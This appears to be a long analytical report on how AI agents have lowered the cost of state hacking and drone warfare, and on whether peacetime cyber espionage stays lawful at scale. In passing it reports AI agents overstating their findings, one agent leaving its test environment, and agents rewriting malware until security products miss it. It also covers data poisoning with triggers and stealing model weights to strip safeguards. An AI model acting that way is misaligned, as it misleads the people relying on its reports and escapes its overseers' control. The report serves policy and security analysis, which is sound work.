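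The AI's real share of the work would be lower, because Claude often overstated what it had found. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The figure is also an estimate for one campaign, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and inferred the AI's share from the speed and volume of requests.

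The group spent little on equipment. It relied mostly on free security-testing tools and wrote software mainly to connect them to Claude.

By the following summer, much smaller groups were working the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations. Its AI agents searched for flaws around the clock, and its work on network equipment turned up more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. In another, a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen access keys, so other customers paid for the computing.

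Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned in the year to March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for orchestration, the ability to organise AI agents into a working campaign, and no longer for technical skill.

These cases probably overstate how far the need for skill has fallen. Anthropic selected them as its most notable, and the students were not beginners. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which reports a trial of AI help in cyberattacks, found signs that novices may gain more from AI than experts. But the model refused requests from half of the participants who used AI,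 and 40 percent of those participants had to ask at least three more times. Such safeguards slow attackers down, but only on models that have them.

### From months to hours

Google's 2026 threat reports show how quickly attackers' use of AI changed. In February, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) stated that no government-backed group had yet gained "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. By May, Google had found the first attack code for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

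In September, Google described attackers who broke into a cloud system, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials, all in under six hours (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Examples in the same report included Chinese and Iranian state-linked groups, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One of the Chinese groups had built an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them.

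In November Google reported an attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that watches for security updates, works out which flaw each one repairs and attacks computers that have not installed it. Google did not name a group or a state. The targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026) wrote in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Google's quoted statement is a little narrower, covering only the discovery and exploitation of flaws. People still built the system and started it.

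Google also counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The August figure is nearly three times the 2025 average, but it covers only one month and counts flaws rather than operations. Attackers can use one flaw in hundreds of intrusions, and most intrusions don't require an unknown flaw. The count also includes attacks that didn't involve AI, and it could rise because defenders have become better at detecting zero-days. The increase fits the view that flaws have become cheaper to find, but it cannot show how much of the rise AI caused.

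On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using autonomous AI tools against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reported that the campaigns had been running since at least October and that people still directed them. The FBI named no victims and gave no count. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" incidents, without separating attempts from successful break-ins. It judged that the tools had changed the tempo of attacks but not, for the most part, the techniques.

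Two campaigns described in the same article illustrate that tempo. Microsoft found that AI agents run by a Chinese state-aligned group had tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. CrowdStrike, a security company, tied another China-based group to attacks on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The attackers planted malware at nine of them.

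Nine successes in 200 attempts is a rate of under 5 percent. Few governments would have accepted that rate when each attempt took a skilled team weeks, but it may be acceptable if an attempt takes a few minutes of someone's attention. As operations take less effort, attempts can therefore increase much faster than successful intrusions, and a state counting hostile acts against it has to decide whether to count all attempts or only the successful ones.

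Both groups used ARTEX, a free security-testing tool released in July 2026. Its developers' page on the code-sharing site GitHub came down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. By late November, a count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet had reached 8,427, and about 90 percent of them had first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to legitimate researchers. Once anyone can copy such tools, it is hard to make them expensive again.

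### What an operation costs in dollars

Intelligence services do not publish their accounts, so cost figures come from tests, and even these are scarce. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer observed in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) that evaluations of AI hacking usually measure the best result a model can reach on a generous budget, so they give little indication of whether an attack is worth its cost.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on GOAD, a practice network with deliberate weaknesses. The models ran inside a harness, software that gives a model tools and organises its work. A complete run cost between $72 and $112. A junior security tester charging $150 an hour would need an estimated 8 to 16 hours for similar coverage, or $1,200 to $2,400. That is roughly 10 to 21 times the cost of the most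 expensive AI run.

The harness mattered as much as the model. The newest model confirmed 31 weaknesses for $112 with the harness, but only 18 for $149 without it. The human figure is an estimate, not the result of a timed trial, and the test network was designed to be broken into, which makes the model's results look better than they would on an ordinary network.

By one estimate, AI cost more than a human expert in a harder test in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three of ten attempts. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that each success cost $2,900 to $3,500 in computing, because an attacker would need three or four attempts on average to succeed once. A human expert would take 14 hours and cost $1,750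 to $2,625.

The comparison was out of date by May, when AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six out of ten attempts, halving the expected number of runs per success. If the price per run stayed the same, Bowley's method gives about $1,450 to $1,750 per success, at or below the bottom of the cost range for a human expert.

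| Test | AI cost | Human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company network, April 2026 | $2,900–3,500 per success | $1,750–2,625 |
| The same network, newer model version, May 2026 | About $1,450–1,750 per success | $1,750–2,625 |
| Practice network with deliberate weaknesses, October 2026 | $72–112 per run | $1,200–2,400 |

The rows suggest that the saving depends heavily on the target. They can't be read as a trend, because the October network was easier. No test here supports the hundredfold fall in cost used in the illustrative calculations above, although the dollar figures leave out the waiting time saved by running operations in parallel.

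AISI's other measurements suggest that human experts' advantage is shrinking quickly. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its earlier estimate of every eight months. Models released that spring exceeded both trends.

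The networks in those tests had no active defences. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security controls and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same result. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

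Analysing stolen data now takes less human work too. In the 2025 campaign, Claude searched stolen databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value, and people reviewed only the final selection. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make it cheaper to tailor an attack to each additional victim. Attackers used to choose between crude attacks on many victims and careful ones on a few. An intelligence service that no longer has to choose can spy on a town council as thoroughly as it once spied on a ministry.

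### Drones became cheap mostly through manufacture

Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, which Russia also produces, is a slow flying bomb with a small piston engine and satellite navigation. It flies to coordinates set before launch, so the basic model needs no AI. Public estimates put its price at about $20,000 to $50,000. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs around $2 million, though it is faster and carries a much larger warhead. The Shahed is cheaper because it has a simple design, uses many commercial parts and is mass-produced.

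Interceptors have often cost far more than the drones they stop. A PAC-3 MSE missile for the American Patriot air defence system costs roughly $4 million, more than 100 times the price of a $35,000 drone. That ratio exaggerates the defender's difficulty, since the missile may protect a power station worth far more than either weapon. The greater problem is often running out of missiles, because factories make hundreds of them a year but thousands of drones.

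Ukraine has partly reversed the price gap with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If each cost $3,000 and one in three hit its target, an interception would cost $9,000, about a quarter of the price of the attacking drone. The interceptors need radar coverage and trained crews near the flight path, which many countries at peace do not have.

So far, AI has mainly helped more drones reach their targets. Many of the small drones used at the front cost around $500 and fail when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that letting software steer the final approach could raise the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

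At a 15 percent hit rate, a $500 drone costs about $3,300 per hit. If a guidance module adds, say, $100 and raises the hit rate to 75 percent, the cost per hit falls to $800, about a quarter as much. A Javelin, a guided anti-tank missile that soldiers fire from the shoulder, costs around $200,000. Most of the difference between that and an $800 hit comes from cheap manufacturing, and a smaller, more recent part comes from AI. AI also reduces the skill a pilot needs, which may matter more than the price to a government that has money but few trained crews.

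Legal arguments about cheap drones are only partly about AI. Even without AI guidance, long-range drones would still be cheap enough to send across a border in large numbers.

### Exposure and political risk

Fast operations are often easy to notice. Google's researchers found that the automated tools were faster but less stealthy, and left plentiful records of their activity for investigators to study afterwards. Those records would be a serious problem for a government that wanted years of undetected access to a foreign ministry.

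Noisy activity helps defenders only if their monitoring detects it, however. AISI let AI agents attack a copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the real ones. A basic commercial alert system, which is the most that many small organisations have, did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event.

Attackers who rent a model from a company risk detection by that company. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because it could see the requests, then banned the accounts and alerted the authorities. Stolen access keys weaken this check because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. Open-weight models remove it because anyone can download and run them privately. AISI found that recent open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Attackers willing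 to wait about half a year for similar capabilities can therefore avoid the provider.

Discovery also used to set hackers back, because once security companies could recognise a piece of malware, the hackers had to build another. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking espionage group, which it linked to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government or the drone industry. In Anthropic's view, AI had shifted the burden back to defenders, at least where they rely on recognising known malware.

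Political risk works differently because it grows with the number of operations. Suppose each operation has a 5 percent chance of leading the victim to publicly accuse the responsible state. With ten operations, the chance of at least one accusation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With a hundred, it is over 99 percent, and the expected number of accusations rises from 0.5 to 5. This calculation treats operations as independent, although one discovery can expose a whole campaign, but the risk still grows with the number of operations. AI lets a government run a hundred operations with the staff it once needed for ten, but it doesn't reduce the political damage from being caught in each one.

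How much the risk of being accused restrains a government depends on the consequences of an accusation. These have often been mild for espionage, as the muted American reactions to Chinese and Russian spying showed, but they could be very severe for an operation that cut off a city's electricity. Falling labour costs therefore weaken the restraint on spying much more than on sabotage.

### Older arguments that serious operations stay hard

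Before AI agents could run intrusions, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. They work inside systems that other people designed, and they must learn how those systems work without being noticed. If they hurry, they learn less, so the effects will be weaker or harder to predict. Aiming for severe damage makes them more likely to be discovered or to lose control of what follows.

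He tested the idea on Russian operations against Ukraine. The hackers who cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 had spent many months preparing, and the power was back within hours. The makers of the 2017 NotPetya malware gave up control in exchange for speed and intensity. It spread very quickly and did great damage, by some accounts costing $10 billion, but it escaped Ukraine and hit companies around the world.

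Max Smeets, a researcher on military cyber forces, argued in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that most states struggle to build such forces because malware is only a small part of what they need. He said they need people, exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He considered people the most important, including analysts, testers, administrators and lawyers as well as hackers. On this account, a poor state could not mount serious operations just by buying a few programs.

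Evidence from 2026 has made both arguments partly outdated. Maschmeyer was right that operations need knowledge of the target, but AI agents now gather it in hours, so the attacker can go faster without giving up as much. The shortage of people that Smeets described has also eased. Anthropic identified the supply of exploits and of skilled operators as the two constraints that had historically limited cyber operations, and described groups that had used AI to loosen both. Early in the year, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited", as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* noted. The December results on AISI's hardest network show that this conclusion no longer describes what models can do.

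Other parts of the arguments have held up. The state campaigns uncovered in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about access and stolen data. They do not show that AI lets a government damage a chosen power station on a chosen day without harming anything else. Control may even get worse when one person supervises many agents, since an agent can misjudge its own success or leave the environment it was meant to stay in, as one did in a company's test in July. Google's finding that automated tools give up stealth to gain speed is also consistent with Maschmeyer's trade-off.

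Organisation still matters for long campaigns. The Chinese group of 2025 seems to have passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions succeeded. The Russian group maintained several kinds of malware, a phishing platform and servers for controlling stolen accounts, and kept refining its instructions to the AI. A lone activist can imitate the break-ins but would find it harder to run such a programme for years or to turn the results into policy.

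BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, similarly reports that AI lets attackers move "faster, not necessarily smarter" and that human capability still matters. That distinction may matter little for the law, since the cost assumption concerns the number of operations, not their sophistication.

### Cheaper defence

Defenders can buy the same models. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an NCSC official said that the British government was finding flaws "that would have taken weeks or months to find". Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Every model that AISI tried on its own systems found something worth fixing.

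Finding a flaw takes less effort than removing it everywhere, though. A software company can publish a repair in an afternoon, but every customer then has to install it, and a hospital or town council may take weeks to do so without disrupting its services. The automated system that Google found in November exploits that delay. Speed doesn't always help attackers either. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language, repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work.

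Better defences lower the share of attempts that succeed, but they do less to lower the number of attempts. If the organisations in the CrowdStrike case had been twice as hard to break into, the attackers might have planted malware at four or five of them instead of nine. They could then have made up the loss by doubling their list of targets, with little extra labour. That works until they run out of targets worth attacking. They may also return the next day to a foreign ministry that has repelled them.

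## Whether spying stays lawful at any scale

Most of the state hacking campaigns investigators uncovered in 2025 and 2026 aimed to steal information, so the law on espionage is more relevant to them than the law on force. Peacetime espionage here means a state secretly collecting information that another state wants to keep secret. It does not include sabotage or election interference, even by an intelligence agency.

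### Why states tolerate peacetime spying

No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general or declares it lawful. The laws of war cover spies only during armed conflict. In 1980 the International Court of Justice ruled on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants, after Iran had accused the Americans of spying from it. The Court found that even proven spying would not justify taking hostages, so it did not have to decide whether the spying was unlawful.

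Nearly every state spies on others and punishes people who spy on it. In 2001, after the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for spying for Russia, the United States expelled 50 Russian diplomats. Governments rarely mention international law in these disputes. In *The Riddle of the Sands*, Terry (2020) found that states accused of spying deny it or keep quiet, and that none has responded that spying is legal. Victims often call the conduct unacceptable, but until recently they almost never called it a breach of international law.

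Custom is hard to identify here because states spy without saying what they think the law allows. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* describes a dispute over whether custom has created special exceptions for espionage, and stresses the strict requirement that the practice be widespread and representative. Secret practice is hard to use as evidence of custom, since other states cannot accept or reject what they cannot see. But it is widely known that governments spy, even if the details stay hidden, and some scholars think such open secrets can shape custom too.

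Some targets have their own legal protection. Diplomatic law makes the official correspondence of embassies and consulates inviolable, so a state that hacks even one consular officer's email account breaks the law. States do this routinely. According to *Scenario 02*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the rule remains in force because victims condemn the breaches and the spying states offer no legal justification for them. Few of the businesses, town councils and universities that hackers could now also target have comparable protection.

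### Theories of why spying is or is not lawful

The most permissive theory holds that states may spy unless a rule forbids it. It relies on the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, which concerned a collision at sea. In that case, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned this way in a 1991 espionage case.

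On this theory the number of operations is irrelevant, because without a rule against spying a million thefts are as lawful as one. The rarity of such operations might still help explain why states never made a rule. *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin 2020) quotes the American law professor Ashley Deeks, who thought states had sensibly concluded that unregulated spying brought high benefits and few costs. This comes close to the cost assumption, though Deeks meant the drawbacks of leaving spying unregulated, not the expense of running a spy. If AI makes foreign spying more damaging, states lose a reason for having no rule, but the spying stays lawful until they adopt one.

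After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the international lawyer Julius Stone gave the permissive view another basis, a system of "reciprocally tolerated espionage". He thought spying was useful when it warned a government of a coming attack but needed limits when it made an attack more likely. His argument depends on both sides spying and gaining from it, but does not require either to spy rarely.

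Lubin's own theory explains why states both spy and punish spies. He uses the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a claim, which puts a duty on someone else, and a liberty, which does not. If no law forbids smoking in the street, a man has a liberty to smoke there, but a neighbour who dislikes the smoke is free to shout at him until he stops. Similarly, a state may spy, and its target may hunt down the agents, jail them and expel diplomats.

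One of Lubin's examples is Germany. When Chancellor Angela Merkel learned in 2013 that the United States was monitoring her communications, she protested that friends do not spy on each other. Two years later it emerged that Germany's foreign intelligence service had spied on European ministries and the Vatican. In Lubin's view, both governments were using their liberty to spy and then resisting the other's use of it.

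He argues that the liberty to spy depends on the purpose. A state may spy to protect its national security or to promote international stability. It abuses the right if it spies for a leader's personal interests, to help commit another unlawful act, to benefit companies or to exploit a former colony. Spying on an adversary's weapons is clearly allowed, while spying to help the state's own tourism industry is clearly an abuse. Much diplomatic and economic spying falls between these examples, and a state that alleges an abuse has to prove it.

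None of these limits concerns quantity. Lubin leaves the conduct of operations to a separate body of rules, which his article does not work out. He also doesn't assume that spying is rare, since he thinks states relied on it more after the UN Charter banned the use of force, and he describes the Cold War as a period of intense surveillance. His theory does seem to depend on spying being risky, although he doesn't say so. The target's freedom to resist mattered a great deal when a spy had to enter the country and risked prison. When software does the spying from abroad, the target government can seldom arrest anyone, so in practice it can only improve its defences, complain publicly and expel people who may have had nothing to do with the operation.

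Terry disagrees. He thinks lawyers should ask whether each act breaks a general rule, rather than whether espionage as a whole is lawful. An intelligence officer who bribes a foreign official exercises one state's power on another's territory and so violates its sovereignty, whether or not anyone calls it spying. Some American officials once agreed, including Christian Herter, then secretary of state, who told a Senate committee in 1960 that "all forms of espionage" violate sovereignty. He had also defended the U-2 flights without claiming that they were legal, arguing that the government would be neglecting its duty if it did nothing to prevent a surprise attack.

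On Terry's theory, spying was unlawful even when it was rare and dangerous, so making it cheaper only increases the number of breaches. The theory's weakness is that, as Terry concedes, governments have had many chances to call spying unlawful and have mostly avoided doing so.

#### The claim that everyone benefits

Some writers defend tolerance of spying by its results, so their arguments are the best place to look for the cost assumption. Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, argued that spying helps states cooperate, especially on arms control. Official inspections follow agreed schedules, so governments can prepare for them. India once hid preparations for a nuclear test because it knew when satellites would pass overhead. North Korea admitted to a secret weapons programme eight years after promising to freeze its nuclear work, and Baker thought better spying might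 have exposed it in time for diplomacy. He argued that governments sign risky agreements more readily if they can secretly check whether the other side is complying.

States have sometimes written this benefit into treaties. In the arms control agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's satellites as a means of verification and promised not to interfere with them. Each gained a claim, in Hohfeld's sense, to watch the other without interference. The permission was narrow and did not cover other methods of spying, such as opening each other's mail.

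Baker describes spying as a readily available option for poorer countries that could not afford satellites, and mentions that Namibia had set up its first central intelligence service only a few years earlier. He does not argue that spying was acceptable because it was rare or expensive. Danger plays a small part in his argument. He defines espionage as something humans do, calls it "a dangerous endeavor", and thinks that a state that shares the results with its allies shows its commitment to them by bearing the risk. Using software to steal files from a distance would carry less risk and so show less commitment.

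Baker's defence, however, justifies spying only as far as it is mutually beneficial. Verifying a disarmament treaty requires information about a few laboratories, bases and officials, and copying the records of thousands of small companies barely helps with that. The benefits stop growing after a certain amount of spying, while the damage to victims can keep rising.

Terry doubts that the benefits were ever large. Spying is ancient, yet a vast number of wars have happened despite it, and faulty or manipulated intelligence helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He adds that much spying seeks economic or diplomatic advantage and has little to do with defence. His point about wars is weaker than he suggests, because nobody can count the wars that good intelligence prevented. His point about economic and diplomatic spying is stronger, because it means that the arguments used to defend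 spying don't cover a large share of it.

### Rule 32 and three views of sovereignty

Lawyers who study hacking have mostly stopped treating espionage as a single activity. *Pragmatism and Principle*, by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, describes an approach that divides intelligence work into particular acts and examines the law on each. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) takes this approach in Rule 32, under which peacetime cyber espionage by a state does not in itself violate international law, but "the method by which it is carried out might do so".

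The manual gives much weight to where the spy is. An agent who secretly enters a country and plugs a USB stick carrying spyware into a government computer violates that country's sovereignty. Most of the manual's experts thought that a colleague who collects the same files over the internet, without damaging anything, generally does not. A state would also break the law if it ran the operation from its embassy, or if it damaged the computers to hide the theft.

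This distinction now has an odd result. Remote spying, which exposes nobody to arrest and which AI has made much cheaper, remains unregulated, while putting an agent in the building is still slow, dangerous and unlawful. No evidence suggests that the experts drew the line because of cost, but in 2017 large-scale remote spying at least required many skilled people.

The manual leaves open whether scale matters. According to The Cipher Brief, its participants could not agree on whether remote spying becomes unlawful at a particular level of severity. The rule's legal basis is also weaker than its wording suggests. Terry noted that the experts cited only one source, an American military manual, for the statement that customary international law does not prohibit espionage, and Lubin says the paragraph they cited does not support it.

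The larger dispute is whether copying data from a foreign server violates sovereignty. States and experts hold three main positions, as Kurosaki describes them.

The African Union, France and Austria treat any unauthorised access by a state as a violation of sovereignty, whatever its effects. Austria's position, published in 2024 after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry, also covers industrial espionage. Iran has also rejected a harm threshold. Terry sets out the reasoning in his later article, *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*. The servers are on the target's territory, and the target's own police would often need a court order to access them. A foreign service that accesses them is therefore exercising governmental power there, wherever its employees are. He compares the intrusion to a foreign police force investigating a crime without permission, which is unlawful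 even if it harms nobody. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called its presence a clear violation of sovereignty without alleging any damage.

Terry also counts China and Russia on this side, since both objected to a treaty clause that sometimes lets one country's authorities access data in another without that country's consent. This is weak evidence, because a government can object to foreign police searches and still believe that its own intelligence service may lawfully hack, and both countries are notorious for hacking.

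The Tallinn Manual's majority and most Western governments accept sovereignty as a rule, but hold that an operation breaches it only if it causes physical damage, loss of function, or interference with work that only a government can do. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada take broadly this position. It prohibits sabotage but not most covert data theft. It also gives states some freedom to conduct their own operations, which Japan relies on for its new active cyber defence, under which officials can access and neutralise foreign servers.

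The United Kingdom does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention. It entered a reservation when NATO's 2020 doctrine on cyber operations treated sovereignty as a rule. The United States has avoided a clear position. The Pentagon's chief lawyer said in 2020 that his department's view had something in common with Britain's, and in 2021 the government said only that a cyber operation could break international law "in certain circumstances". Terry lists the United States among supporters of a harm threshold, while Kurosaki thinks it has chosen not to commit itself.

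That vagueness is useful to some countries. The law professor Matthew Waxman, whom Terry quotes, observed in 2011 that the United States was especially good at penetrating other countries' systems, so its planners might not want tight legal limits on doing so. A country that was mostly a victim of such intrusions would lose less from a clear rule.

### From the personnel files to Microsoft Exchange

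The theft of American personnel files that came to light in 2015 fitted the old attitude to spying. The hackers took records on millions of people, but from a single government agency with obvious intelligence value. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the NSA, called it "honorable espionage work". The number of people affected made little difference to him, apparently because the target was conventional.

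American reactions changed when hackers began to pass through thousands of networks. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers exploited only about one in 425 of the customers that had probably installed the tampered update. In *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?* (2021), Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, and the researcher Ian Ward reported that the hackers sent a command that permanently disabled their own access to 99 percent of potential victims. Alperovitch and Ward thought the likely reason was stealth, since exploiting fewer networks is less likely to attract attention. By some estimates, the hackers had access to the chosen networks for close to nine months.

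In Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder*, Michael Schmitt tested the operation against the main rules. He concluded that it was not a use of force because it caused no injury, physical damage or permanent loss of function. It was not intervention either, because the hackers collected information without compelling the United States to decide anything, although the stolen files might later help Russia to coerce Washington.

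The remaining question was whether the operation had violated sovereignty. Schmitt thought the best argument that it had was that victims might have to replace equipment they could no longer trust, which would count as damage. He considered this quite a stretch, because victims would be replacing the equipment in response to discovering the spying. Nor had anyone treated espionage alone as interference with a government's functions, even when it targeted defence networks. He concluded that on the known facts the operation did not appear to violate international law. He added that states "cannot have it both ways", so the same standard had to apply to American spying.

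In early 2021, Chinese hackers began a limited spying campaign against Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server, using four flaws unknown to Microsoft. In late February, after learning that a fix was coming, they scanned practically the whole internet for vulnerable servers and broke into those they found. Axios' *Cyber war scales up with new Microsoft hack* reported that 30,000 customers were affected in the United States and many more elsewhere, though some experts suspected that other groups had joined in. The hackers left web shells on many servers. These small scripts let someone return later, and the fix did not remove them. Some of the scripts lacked strong passwords, so criminals could use them too.

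Mass intrusion predates AI agents. In 2021 a government could already break into tens of thousands of servers automatically, but it could not easily search each one for what was worth taking. Alperovitch and Ward compared the Exchange hackers to a burglar who grabs everything in sight and plans to sort through it later. AI agents can now do much of that sorting, which removes one reason most of those intrusions led to nothing further.

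Several Americans argued that the method took these operations beyond ordinary espionage, and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said the scale of SolarWinds did so. Alperovitch and Ward disagreed with her. They considered SolarWinds acceptable under existing norms because it was targeted and destroyed nothing, and compared it to the CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to foreign governments for decades. They criticized only the Exchange operation, which had left thousands of bystanders open to ransomware. In their view, the number of networks hackers enter matters less than the number they leave exposed.

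David Fidler, a lawyer at the Council on Foreign Relations, found it hard to turn either complaint into a legal one. In *SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange* (2021), he argued that leaving the scripts on servers was not force or intervention and had not caused the kind of damage that would clearly violate sovereignty. If criminals used the scripts, China would not be responsible unless it had instructed or directed the criminals. At that point, the US government had not claimed that either operation was illegal. Fidler thought proportionality could inform new limits on how states spy, which would change the law.

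Axios noted that the alarm rested on an assumption that governments had chosen their targets more precisely when they sponsored attacks. Officials accepted espionage partly because it had usually been aimed at particular targets. Careful selection made sense when each target took time and risked exposing the operation, so this supports the cost assumption as an account of how states behaved, but it does not show that the law ever required precision.

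### The same campaign at two sizes

Suppose a state uses AI agents to copy files from 30 foreign organisations, about as many as in the 2025 campaign that Anthropic detected. It damages nothing, coerces nobody and avoids diplomatic correspondence. Then suppose it runs the same campaign against 30,000 organisations. If each target took one hour of a person's attention, the small campaign would need 30 hours of work and the large one would need about 15 people for a year, which a large intelligence service could staff.

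| Position | 30 targets | 30,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access (African Union, France, Austria) | Unlawful: 30 intrusions | Unlawful: 30,000 intrusions |
| Damage, loss of function or interference with government work (Tallinn majority) | Probably lawful | Theft still lawful, but some accidental damage is likely |
| No separate sovereignty rule (United Kingdom) | Lawful without coercion | Lawful without coercion |
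| No clear position (United States) | Probably ordinary espionage | Uncertain, with objections to the method likely |

Only the strict rule clearly forbids both campaigns, though size still affects how strong the countermeasures may be. Rights also belong to states, not to individual victims, so if the 30,000 organisations were spread evenly across 60 countries, each government would have 500 intrusions to complain about, and a small country might not notice most of them.

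Under the Tallinn majority's test, 30,000 harmless thefts do no more damage than 30. But attackers rarely control every effect of an intrusion. Suppose one intrusion in a thousand accidentally disables a system, and that the accidents are independent. A campaign of 30 intrusions then has about a 3 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰) of causing at least one accident. A campaign of 30,000 is practically certain to cause one, and the expected number is 30. Larger campaigns are therefore more likely to cross a harm threshold, but only through accidents. Only about 30 of the 30,000 intrusions would cross it, unless states count the intrusions together, as Canada would.

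The harm test may also miss the cost of cleaning up. If each of the 30,000 victims spent $5,000 checking and rebuilding its systems, the total would be $150 million, even though nothing had physically broken. Schmitt left open whether having to reload an operating system counts as damage. A government that wanted the harm test to cover mass theft could start by arguing that it does, without adopting the strict rule.

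The British position would treat both campaigns alike, because losing files does not force a government to change a policy, however many organisations lose them. A state might later threaten to publish what it stole, and that threat could be coercive, but the theft itself would not be. The American position is harder to predict. Officials accepted a very large theft from a single agency in 2015 and objected to intrusions across thousands of networks in 2021, but they did not say in either case that a rule had been broken.

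Under Lubin's theory, the answer depends on why the state is spying. Spying on thirty defence ministries and arms makers would be easy to justify, but it is hard to see how 30,000 organisations, most of them small, could all bear on threats to national security. The state could reply that it had to search widely because it did not know where the threats were. Lubin accepts that intelligence agencies pursue unknown dangers, so his test would probably rule out only part of the campaign, and only if the victims could prove the state's purpose.

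The European Court of Human Rights has set a precedent for treating mass collection differently without banning it. In 2018 it held that Sweden's bulk interception of communications for national security was in itself within a government's discretion. The Grand Chamber accepted this in principle in 2021 but ruled that Sweden's safeguards were inadequate. These rulings concern a state's duty to respect people's privacy, not its duty to respect other governments. No equivalent system of safeguards applies between states.

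### Whether stolen AI models will change powerful states' minds

Kurosaki thinks pressure for the strict rule will now come from the countries that have resisted it. His argument, published in July 2026, concerns the theft of model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The theft causes no damage under the Tallinn test because the original keeps working normally, and it doesn't meet the British test because it compels no government decision.

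Governments meanwhile describe these assets as vital. Britain calls AI computing infrastructure a critical strategic asset. The Biden administration put export controls on the weights of advanced models, and in June 2026 an American executive order told agencies to prioritize defending AI systems. Kurosaki contrasts weights with the stolen personnel files, which gave China information about American capabilities. Weights are the capability itself, so he finds it harder to justify dismissing their theft in the same way.

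He also warns of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that the model behaves badly when given a particular trigger. Researchers showed that $60 would have been enough to poison parts of the data used to train major AI models. The damage might go unnoticed for months or years. A rule based on harm would help the victim only after the fault appeared, but if the attacker had broken into a system, a rule against unauthorised access would apply from the moment of the intrusion.

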